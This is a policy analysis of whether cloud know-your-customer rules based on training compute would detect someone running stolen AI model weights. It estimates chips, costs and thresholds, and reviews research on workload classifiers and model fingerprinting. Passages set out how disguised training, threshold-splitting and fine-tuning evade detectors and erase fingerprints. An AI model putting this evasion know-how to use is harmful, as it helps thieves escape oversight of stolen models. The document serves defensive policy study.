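**Training a smaller model on the outputs.** A thief may use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the stolen model's outputs, to get many of the same abilities in a model that costs less to run. Generating the outputs is inference, so only the smaller model's training could be reportable. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²² operations, about one two-thousandth of the threshold, and the model would have too few weights to be a dual-use foundation model. The operations used to train the stolen model would not count toward the threshold, because they went into a different model.

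If the original training counts, the provider would have to report a fine-tuning run of 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations but not a distillation run 200 times as large, even though both let the thief exploit the stolen model's abilities. Commerce could have corrected this by treating distilled models as having "technical parameters of concern", but nothing in the draft indicates that it planned to.

**Further reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A thief could use it, for example, to make a stolen model better at finding software vulnerabilities. Reinforcement learning meets the definition of training if the scored attempts count as data, which they almost certainly do.

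Such runs can be much larger than ordinary fine-tuning, and a government with a stolen model and a large budget could conceivably exceed 10²⁶ operations on rented machines. The provider would then have a strong reason to report the run even if the original training did not count. With a smaller run, the provider would face the same uncertainty as with fine-tuning and would also have to decide which operations to include. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which would be inference if done on its own, and neither the order nor the draft specifies whether to count it.

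The proposal also leaves open whether to add earlier and later training together. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations before the theft and the thief adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If Commerce counted only pre-training, as the preamble suggests it might, the model would stay below the threshold. If it counted all training, the thief's additional training would make the model a large one, and the rental would be a covered transaction.

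### "Obtaining or using" a large model

One sentence in the preamble's discussion of penalties appears to go further than section 7.308. The Bureau wrote that a provider would commit a violation by failing to inform Commerce about a covered transaction that might result in a customer "obtaining or using" a large model, and a thief who serves a stolen model is plainly using one.

The draft regulation does not contain this wording. Of the eight kinds of conduct that section 7.309 prohibits, the relevant one is failing to submit required reports, which under section 7.308 are reports on training. Section 7.305, which sets out how Commerce would assess the risks at each provider, also refers to foreign persons who "train" a large model. Even the sentence in the preamble is limited to "covered" transactions, which must involve training. The Bureau was probably paraphrasing loosely, since training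 a model is one way of obtaining it. A court may consult a preamble when a rule is unclear, but would probably not use it to impose a duty that the rule leaves out. The word "using" might still give some support to the view that fine-tuning a finished large model is reportable.

If the Bureau had put the phrase into section 7.308, providers would have had to report foreign customers who served large models, and perhaps those who only copied the weights onto a rented disk. They would also have had to report a foreign bank that ran a published model of the same size, so they would have needed to know which model each customer was running. The preamble's sentence applies when a provider "knows or should know" of the transaction. This sounds more like a negligence test than the definition of knowledge in section 7.301 does, and it would have given providers more reason to investigate.

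Section 7.310 lets anyone who learns of a likely violation of the rule notify Commerce, but running stolen weights does not violate the rule, even if it breaks other laws. A developer who traced its stolen model to a rented cluster could use this section to complain about a provider's failure to check identities or file reports, but not about the theft.

### Why the government chose training

There were good reasons to concentrate on training. Egan and Heim (2023) set out the case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published the month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. They proposed that providers verify and monitor customers whose use of AI chips reached a threshold, and suggested setting it initially at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers could apply the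 threshold without looking at a customer's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use and the speed of each chip gives the most operations the customer could have performed.

Few customers would reach such a threshold. According to Egan and Heim, it would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, and GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. A customer who wants thousands of scarce chips in one connected cluster usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order before the work begins. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. For customers whose needs were uncertain at the start, they proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They argued that a threshold low enough to capture every AI model would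 burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

Training also comes before any use of a model, so a government that learns of a training run when it starts has time to assess the developer first. The provider can also cut off the developer's access to the machines during the run.

Egan and Heim foresaw that some customers would try to evade the threshold by dividing a large project into smaller ones, as people once split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit at American banks. They recommended that providers share information to detect this. Section 7.308 has no rule for adding up a customer's purchases from several providers. Egan and Heim also listed warning signs, such as a customer whose usage suggests training when its stated purpose suggests running a finished model. This sign would not expose a thief who serves stolen weights, because the thief can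 tell the provider that the machines are for running a finished model, and the usage will match.

Egan and Heim explicitly left out inference, though they thought overseeing the computing behind it might become useful later. They suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and closer scrutiny above the threshold, much like the two parts of the 2024 proposal. In his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, President Biden described the new requirements as applying to foreign persons who use American cloud services, "including to train" large models. The records would thus cover other uses as well as training, but the order called for a separate report only on training.

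Order 14110 dealt with theft mainly as a risk for developers to prevent. Section 4.2(a) directed Commerce to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. It also required reports from anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster, but not from someone who acquired weights without developing a model. Officials had considered what people might do with finished models, since section 4.6 names fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards as risks when a developer publishes its weights. But that section called for a public consultation and a report to the President, and imposed no duties on cloud providers.

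The proposal's focus on training assumes that anyone with a powerful model either trained it or got access from a developer who can control its use. If so, a government that knows about every large training run also knows whom to question about dangerous models. This assumption fails when weights are stolen or published, although with published weights everyone at least knows that other people have them. After a theft, the government may already have the developer's full account of the original training run, but that account would not identify the thief, who does not need another run of that size.

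In Egan and Heim's scheme, the thief would be among the many customers far below the threshold. The fine-tuning run in the example uses 0.00024 percent of 10²⁶ operations, so it would trigger neither warning. BSA pointed out that a provider may not be able to tell what its machines are doing. Even if a provider counted every operation for that reason, serving the model would not reach the threshold quickly. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each fragment, so the thief could generate about 125 trillion fragments with the 400-billion-weight model before the total reached 10²⁶.

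## How much computing a thief would need to rent

The 400-billion-weight model in the earlier calculations is small by the standards of late 2026, and it uses every weight to process each token, or fragment of text. Many of the largest models now have a different design, called mixture of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model needs enough memory for all its weights (also called parameters), but the computing per token depends only on the active weights, which are the ones used for that token.

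Suppose the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 2 terabytes. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, and inference about 2. The thief rents H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 30 percent of that in practice. The operation counts leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long texts, so the results are rough.

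### The smallest useful rental

Storing 2,000 gigabytes of weights would fill all the memory of 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. A running model also needs a cache for each conversation, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. With 64 chips, the thief has 5,120 gigabytes, which leaves 3,120 for users' conversations.

The thief could also compress the model to 4 bits per parameter. It would then fit on 13 H100s, though it might lose some ability if the developer had not trained it for that format. Either way, serving even one user takes dozens of gigabytes on each of many chips, because the whole model has to be in memory before it can produce anything.

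At 30 percent use, the 64 chips perform 64 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 1.92 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The time they would need to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Order 14110's interim test is

10²⁶ ÷ (1.92 × 10¹⁶) = 5.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 165 years.

Even at full theoretical speed they would need 50 years. The order's other condition, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, corresponds to 100,000 H100s, about 1,560 times as many as the thief has. (The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule corresponds to about 760.)

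Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, a generous amount for changing its behaviour, takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

 The 64 chips would finish in just under nine hours, having used about 1/167,000 of the threshold.

The standard way of adjusting every weight keeps about 16 bytes of working data in memory per parameter, or 32 terabytes in total, which would take 400 H100s. A thief with 64 H100s would more likely use a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This needs somewhat fewer operations, so the nine-hour estimate is somewhat high.

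The developer's own training run might not have reached 10²⁶ operations either. With 100 billion active parameters, a run reaches that total only after training on about 167 trillion tokens. A developer who stopped at 30 trillion would have used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would fall short of the interim test even if Commerce counted the original training.

### What the chips cost

In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from specialised AI clouds averaged $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large general-purpose clouds can cost more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prepaid capacity at $5.97.

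At $2.74 per chip-hour, renting the 64 chips costs $175 an hour, $4,200 a day or $1.5 million a year ($3.3 million a year at Amazon's price). The fine-tuning run uses 556 chip-hours and costs about $1,500. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes 93 million chip-hours and costs roughly $250 million, however many chips are used.

A thief may have more trouble finding chips to rent than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in rental prices and attributes the rush for GPUs partly to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models. When chips are this scarce, a thief might have to sign a longer contract or accept slower machines.

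### Kimi K3 as a check

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, published the weights of Kimi K3. The model is close in size to the example, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active per token. Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights at 4 bits, so the files take up 1.56 terabytes rather than 2.8. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators.

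Far fewer chips will do. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a test of the model on 32 H100s, which the cloud company rented to itself at $2 per chip-hour, its discounted rate for machines it can reclaim at any time. Dividing the model's size by the 80 gigabytes of memory on each chip gives a minimum of 20 chips. But Hyperstack split every layer evenly across the chips, which the model's dimensions allow only for certain numbers of chips. Of those numbers, only 32 worked with 80-gigabyte chips. The 25 chips in the example would probably become 32 for similar reasons.

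Setup took about 52 minutes, more than half of it spent downloading the weights, and cost $55. A thief uploading 2 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would need at least four and a half hours, but could then have the model running within minutes.

The model ran slowly, producing 5.8 tokens per second for one user and 14 for four users together. Hyperstack had connected the machines by ordinary Ethernet, and H100s lack the circuits for calculating directly with Kimi K3's 4-bit numbers. At 14 tokens per second, the chips were doing about 0.01 percent of the arithmetic they were capable of, and output cost about $1,270 per million tokens, compared with the $15 that Moonshot charges.

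Better hardware makes a big difference. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can hold Kimi K3. On 16 related GB300 chips, a single user got 118 tokens per second, or 370 with a small helper model that drafts tokens for the large one to check. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of renting a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, eight cost about $87 an hour, about the same as 32 H100s at $2.74 each.

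Anyone running Kimi K3 also benefits from software that its developer helped to prepare. Somebody who steals a proprietary model with an unpublished design would have to steal the matching code too, or write it, and the first version would probably be inefficient. That inefficiency might not last long. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that engineers improved the performance of another very large model a hundredfold in 26 days.

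### DeepSeek's service as a check

The best public figures for a large service come from DeepSeek. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, it used an average of 226.75 machines and at most 278, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each machine had eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The average was therefore 1,814 chips, which cost $87,072 a day at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

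Users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. DeepSeek's software took 342 billion of the input tokens from its cache, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* recounts, which left 434 billion to compute. DeepSeek's models of the time had 37 billion active parameters, so the day's work came to

434 × 10⁹ × 2 × 37 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10²² operations.

At that rate, one of the most popular AI services of early 2025 would have taken eight and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

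The figures also show that the assumption of 30 percent use is optimistic for serving. Over the whole day, DeepSeek got about 20 percent of its chips' theoretical maximum. The Decoder reports rates per machine of 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. Excluding cached tokens, the input rate amounts to 30 percent use and the output rate to 14 percent. Output is less efficient because the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. A less efficient thief would take even longer to reach the threshold.

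### Four scales of use

Suppose 20 experts use the stolen model to look for software vulnerabilities, and for each of them it reads two million new tokens and writes one million a day. At a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, the group would need about 23,000 years to reach 10²⁶. It would still have to rent the 64 chips needed to hold the model, though most of their capacity would go unused. Renting them for eight hours on each of 250 working days would cost about $350,000 a year, which a successful criminal group could afford.

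Software agents can keep the same chips busy day and night. Suppose 1,000 of them each write 20 tokens per second, about the speed of DeepSeek's service, and read 20 tokens for each one they write. Much of what an agent reads is text it has already seen, and Moonshot reports that over 90 percent of the input for coding work on its service comes from its cache. If 90 percent of the thief's input is cached, the model has to process 40,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 tokens of output per second. At DeepSeek's overall efficiency, about 60 H100s could do this.

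Memory may again be the limit. The 64 chips have about 3 gigabytes of free memory per agent, and agents with long histories could need more. In Hyperstack's test, the cache had room for only about 140,000 tokens across all conversations. A thief might therefore need two or three times as many chips, but the agents would perform the same number of operations, so they would still take about 260 years to reach 10²⁶. A state running 100,000 agents would need at least 6,000 chips, costing $144 million a year, and would pass the threshold in about two years and eight months.

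A commercial service handling DeepSeek's early-2025 traffic with the stolen model would need 2.7 times as many operations as DeepSeek's own model, because the stolen model has more active parameters. The service would need about 4,900 H100s, cost $118 million a year and reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three years. A national service with 10,000 chips would get there in about a year at 30 percent use, or a year and a half at DeepSeek's efficiency. Those 10,000 chips would reach only a tenth of the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

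A thief selling access to the model could also split the service across many cloud providers, because each group of 64 chips can run its own copy without exchanging data with the others. Customers' payments might cover the rent. If a group generated 20,000 tokens per second and the thief sold them all at Moonshot's price, output tokens alone would bring in about $26,000 a day, six times the group's rent.

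**Large-scale reinforcement learning.** Each token takes about 8 operations per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. A million tasks with 64 attempts each, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, come to 1.28 trillion tokens and 10²⁴ operations, or 1 percent of the threshold. At 14 percent utilization for generation and 30 percent for training, a thousand H100s would finish in about 51 days, at a cost of $3.4 million. The 2024 proposal neither included nor excluded the operations spent on generating attempts. Leaving them out would lower the total by a quarter.

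A run a hundred times larger would pass 10²⁶ operations and cost over $300 million. Only a government or a large company could pay for that, and the run would itself be a major development project. Software is a smaller obstacle than it was. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced open-source tools for reinforcement learning on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, though a thief would have to adapt them to a model with a different design.

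### A model ten times larger

A stolen model with 20 trillion parameters, a trillion of them active per token, would take up 20 terabytes and need at least 250 H100s, or 640 with the same proportion of free memory as before. Each token would also take ten times as many operations.

For both models, the table shows what share of 10²⁶ operations a full reinforcement learning run would use and what share the other uses would reach after a year.

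| Use | H100s, 2 trillion parameters | Share of 10²⁶ | H100s, 20 trillion parameters | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 expert users | 64 | 0.004% | 640 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 agents | 64 | 0.4% | 640 | 4% |
| Service with DeepSeek's 2025 traffic | 4,900 | 32% | 49,000 | 320% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.28 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10% |

Small teams remain far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with either model. Fine-tuning the larger model on a billion tokens would take nine hours on 640 chips, cost about $15,000 and use 1/17,000 of that threshold. The conclusion about commercial services does change, because a service with DeepSeek's traffic would pass the threshold in less than four months.

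A thief would also find it much harder to rent enough chips for the larger model discreetly. Renting 640 H100s for a year costs $15 million, and few new customers ask for that many. The thief would need fewer of the newer B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so about 70 could hold the model. If the developer had enlarged the model only by adding experts, leaving 100 billion parameters active, the thief would need more memory but hardly any more operations. A threshold based on operations would then be no more likely to catch the thief than with the smaller model, even though the rental would be ten times as large.

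## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's workload

A provider that only counted operations would miss most people running stolen weights, but it also collects other data about each rental when it maintains the machines and bills the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists this data, based on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers held between October 2023 and February 2024.

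### Data from running and billing the machines

The table condenses their inventory.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment card, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
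| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers do not normally see it |

Billing data are the most reliable, because a customer can't use 64 chips while appearing to use eight. A provider can use them to calculate the upper limit on operations that Egan and Heim wanted to use, as well as the largest model that the chips' memory could hold. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their networks, and they charge for storage by size. A provider could therefore know when a customer brought in 2 terabytes, and from which address, without knowing what the files contained.

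Traffic between machines shows which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (2025), a paper on diagnosing faults in training clusters, describes customers' jobs as black boxes to the engineers who run the platform. Its method uses about a minute of network records to link every pair of chips that exchanged data, then merges the linked pairs into groups, each of which is one job. This works because a chip in a training job communicates only with other chips in the same job. But traffic inside a single machine does not pass through the network switches. The eight B300s that can hold Kimi K3 fit in one server, so a customer could run a model of that size without any traffic between machines.

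Whether a provider can get readings from inside a machine depends on who controls the machine. Software on the machine can read the counters on Nvidia's chips for power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. If the provider manages that software, it can collect the readings continuously. A customer who rents a whole physical server usually installs the operating system, so the provider may have no program there that it can trust to read the counters. The provider would still have its own power meters and network switches.

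### What contracts and encryption hide

According to Heim and colleagues, providers do not open customers' code or data without permission unless the law or the need to keep the machines working requires it. Their contracts say so, and some providers audit their own employees' access. Customers insist on this because they keep trade secrets and personal data on the providers' machines.

A customer can stop the provider from reading stored files by encrypting them before upload and keeping the key. Encrypted connections also hide the prompts and answers that pass between a model and its users, though not the size and timing of each packet. Encryption protects the weights least while the model is running, because a chip cannot ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights. The machine has to decrypt them first, and a provider that controls the underlying system might then be able to copy them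 from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a cloud provider from seeing a customer's data and code while they are in use. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the provider's software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. It protects stolen weights as effectively as hospital records, but it does not hide how many chips the customer rents, how much power they draw or how much data they send.

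The same feature can let a customer prove one thing about a workload, such as which evaluation it ran on a model, without revealing the rest. In principle, a company hosting a published model could prove that its machines had loaded exactly the published weights. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in production. The techniques would also need the customer's cooperation.

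### How training and inference differ

A provider that cannot look inside a workload has to infer what it is from external signs such as power draw. Each training step has three parts: a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions; a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight; and an optimiser update, which applies the adjustments. Inference uses only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update distinguishes training most clearly. The chip probably spends the update moving data to and from memory rather than calculating, so it draws less power than in the rest of the step.

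On a large cluster, thousands of chips perform each of these steps together and exchange results before starting the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, in which calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of the time and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. A meter on the building's power supply could detect this pattern.

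Serving a model is less regular than training one. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of heavy calculation, while writing the answer takes many light steps, one per token. The serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so power use fluctuates irregularly. A service also receives requests from outside and sends answers all day, whereas a training run exchanges little data with the outside once it has its training data.

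Training and inference also differ in where they can run. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that training is hard to relocate because its chips have to stay closely synchronised, while an operator can copy an inference service to several places near its users. One large block of chips in a single building therefore suggests training, and several smaller groups in different regions suggest inference.

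Reinforcement learning has features of both, because writing the attempts is inference and only the later adjustment of the weights is training. Measurements of the time spent writing vary widely:

- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 percent of each step for a model with 32 billion weights, and 58 percent when the researchers lengthened the answers.
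- *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70 percent of the computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model at the same maximum length, and over 95 percent at 32,000 tokens or more.

Much of the variation comes from the length of the answers, which have been getting longer. According to *SortedRL*, one round of writing answers typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading model with 32 billion weights, and memory speed limits it as in ordinary serving. A five-minute power recording could fall entirely within such a round and contain no training.

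Over several hours, the provider might still notice the workload alternating between writing attempts and updating the weights. The chips would pause or change rhythm at each update, and the new weights would have to travel to the chips that write the next attempts. The workload would also have few outside users, but so would a company's overnight job summarising ten million documents, which also runs in large batches at regular intervals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, the line between them may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

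### How well researchers can tell them apart

Evidence that a cloud provider can identify a customer's workload was thin when Heim and colleagues assessed it in 2024. In the most relevant experiments, researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on data from over 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. It distinguished ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that the result would hold in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator.

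Of several 2026 studies that dealt directly with AI training, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), is the closest to a cloud provider's position. They read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Reading the counters does not slow the customer's job. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used 30-second stretches of data to separate training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly labelled 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the non-training work as training.

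Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise and retrained it after each round. Against a disguise it had not seen before, it was right 95.2 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the disguise exploited knowledge of an earlier version's inner workings. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. These results assume that the customer cannot tamper with the readings, which is more plausible on a machine the provider manages than on a rented physical server.

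A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded it running 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises without having been trained on them. It detected only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, but adding a rule aimed at the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 percent.

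Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that departed from it, rather than teaching a program what training looks like. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held for each of 64 chips separately, a provider would get about 175 false alarms a day and would have to require alarms from several chips at once. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model of 168 million weights. He also found that errors in the recordings of declared work could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

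Metering a building's power supply would be much simpler than putting a probe on every chip. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of such data, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For a cluster that only runs inference, that rate means almost three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Combining a whole day's evidence cut the rate to about 0.1 percent per run, and the method still caught 87 percent of the runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard. The study's weakness is its simulated inference, which the researchers designed themselves and have not compared with recordings from a real service. They also warn that the method would misclassify lawful inference as training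 when it has a regular rhythm, as it can when a customer processes data in bulk.

All four studies are about detecting hidden training, but a thief who serves a stolen model is running inference. A perfect classifier would label that work "inference", which would match the thief's own account of it. The methods would be more useful against fine-tuning. Even the nine-hour run on 64 chips would give a provider more than a thousand 30-second stretches to examine, but the provider would learn only that the customer was fine-tuning a model, as many lawful customers do.

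### A large model or a stolen one

A provider may well be able to tell that a customer is running inference on a large model. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale inference. The number of chips alone does not reveal the model's size, because 64 H100s can hold one model with 2 trillion weights or dozens of copies of a small one. Network traffic would help, because the parts of a model spread over several machines have to exchange data for every token, while separate copies do not. Memory use is less informative, because common serving software reserves most of a chip's memory in advance, whatever the size of the model.

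Finer distinctions are possible. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called Wave, which used 24 detailed performance counters to identify the type of inference workload with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. But collecting the data made the workload take 13 to 54 times as long, so no provider could run Wave continuously on customers' machines.

Some misuse, such as a large search for software vulnerabilities, might show up as an unusual amount of inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says it is uncertain whether such use is exceptional enough for a cloud provider to notice. It becomes less exceptional as the lawful use of agents grows. A thousand agents writing code for a software company can use about as many chips, in a similar way, as a thousand agents looking for ways into other people's networks.

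A cloud provider cannot tell from memory use, power draw or traffic whether a customer's model weights are stolen. Power and traffic depend on the calculations a chip performs, which are the same whether or not the customer has a right to the weights. A company lawfully hosting Kimi K3, which is close in size to the stolen model in the earlier example, would use similar amounts of memory and power and exchange similar traffic with its users. Thousands of customers can lawfully host open-weight models this way, and others run private models that they trained or licensed.

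The provider might learn slightly more from how the weights arrived. A company that hosts a published model often downloads it from a well-known public site, and the provider can see the network address it downloads from. A thief's weights would come from somewhere else, but so would the weights of any company that had fine-tuned a model on its own machines.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling inference, and finds that cloud platforms already have more of the necessary tools than people debating regulation assume. But these tools are much less effective against capable customers who do not cooperate, and a thief with stolen weights may be such a customer.

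### Recognising a particular model

To find out whether a customer has a particular developer's model, someone has to compare the customer's model with the developer's. The table shows what each kind of comparison would require.

| Method | What the owner supplies | What the tester needs from the customer | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare files | Short codes calculated from the files | The unencrypted files | Not normally |
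| Compare weights | The weights, or measurements of them | The unencrypted weights | Not normally |
| Compare internal calculations | The model | A way to run the customer's copy and read its intermediate results | No |
| Ask test questions | Questions and the expected answers | A way to send prompts | Only if the customer's service is open to it |
| Compare encrypted traffic | Recordings of the model in use | Packet sizes and times | Yes, if it captures them |

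The simplest way to check for stolen weights is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. The model's owner could give a provider the hashes without revealing anything useful about the model, and an exact match would be almost conclusive. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so compressing or fine-tuning the model would prevent a match.

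Researchers have therefore looked for features, called fingerprints, that survive such changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) divides fingerprinting methods into those that compare weights and those that compare internal representations, the intermediate results a model computes while processing a text. Its own method tracks how these results change as the text passes through the model. In a modified copy they change much as they do in the source model, while in models from different families they change differently.

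A third group of methods needs only the model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the owner has full access to its own model but may only be able to send prompts to the suspect one over the internet. A good fingerprint should appear in any model derived from the owner's but not in models trained independently. These methods suit an owner who suspects a public chatbot. If the thief keeps the model for a private team, neither the owner nor the provider can prompt it.

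An owner can also fingerprint a model before anyone steals it by training a secret response into it. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or remove some of these fingerprints. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 6,000 to 52,000 examples reduced the success rate of one earlier method to nearly zero. Another method's fingerprints survived in some models but disappeared completely from others. The paper's results suggest that fingerprints based on what a model has memorised last longer.

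Encrypted traffic is the only item in the table that a provider already has access to. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open-weight models and identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time, using only the size, direction and timing of the packets. Most of the information was in the bursts of traffic carrying the server's answers. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was 92 percent. In a separate test with ten models, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts.

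This is impressive for an observer who cannot read the text, but the classifier only had to choose from a short list of models that the researchers had already recorded. A provider would face many unknown models and would need a recording of the stolen one. The owner's recordings might not match what the provider sees, because the pattern depends on the serving software and hardware as well as the weights. Further training also changes the pattern. The classifier could distinguish two models with the same underlying design, one of which had received extra training in science. A stolen model that the thief had fine-tuned and served with different software might therefore look like a new model.

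If someone had access to the customer's weights or outputs, a reliable match with an unpublished model would be much stronger evidence of stolen weights than any power reading, because hardly anyone but the owner can lawfully have a copy. Matching the model is therefore a smaller problem than getting access, which contracts and encryption are designed to prevent.

### One thief among 50,000 customers

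Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers with comparable workloads, one of whom is using stolen weights. Suppose also that it has a test that catches 90 percent of customers using stolen weights and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful customers. This assumed accuracy is generous, since no published test can recognise stolen weights from the signals that providers already collect.

The test would wrongly flag 1 percent of 49,999 customers, or about 500. It would flag the thief with a probability of 0.9. The chance that any one flagged customer is the thief is therefore

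0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500) = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560.

If an analyst needed a day to look into each case, the 500 false flags would take one person about two years. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would produce about 1,530 false flags. Even at the 1 percent rate that produces 500, monthly testing would wrongly flag about 11 percent of lawful customers, or some 5,700, at least once in a year if the errors fell on different customers each time.

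A second signal can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, so that a lawful customer who sets off one is no more likely than other lawful customers to set off the other. If the provider investigates only customers flagged by both, false flags fall from 500 to 1 percent of that, or five. The thief sets off both signals with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. About one in seven of the customers investigated would then be the thief, though the chance of missing the thief rises from 10 to 19 percent. If the provider instead investigated anyone who set off either signal, it would catch the thief 99 percent of the time but would also have to check about 1,000 lawful customers.

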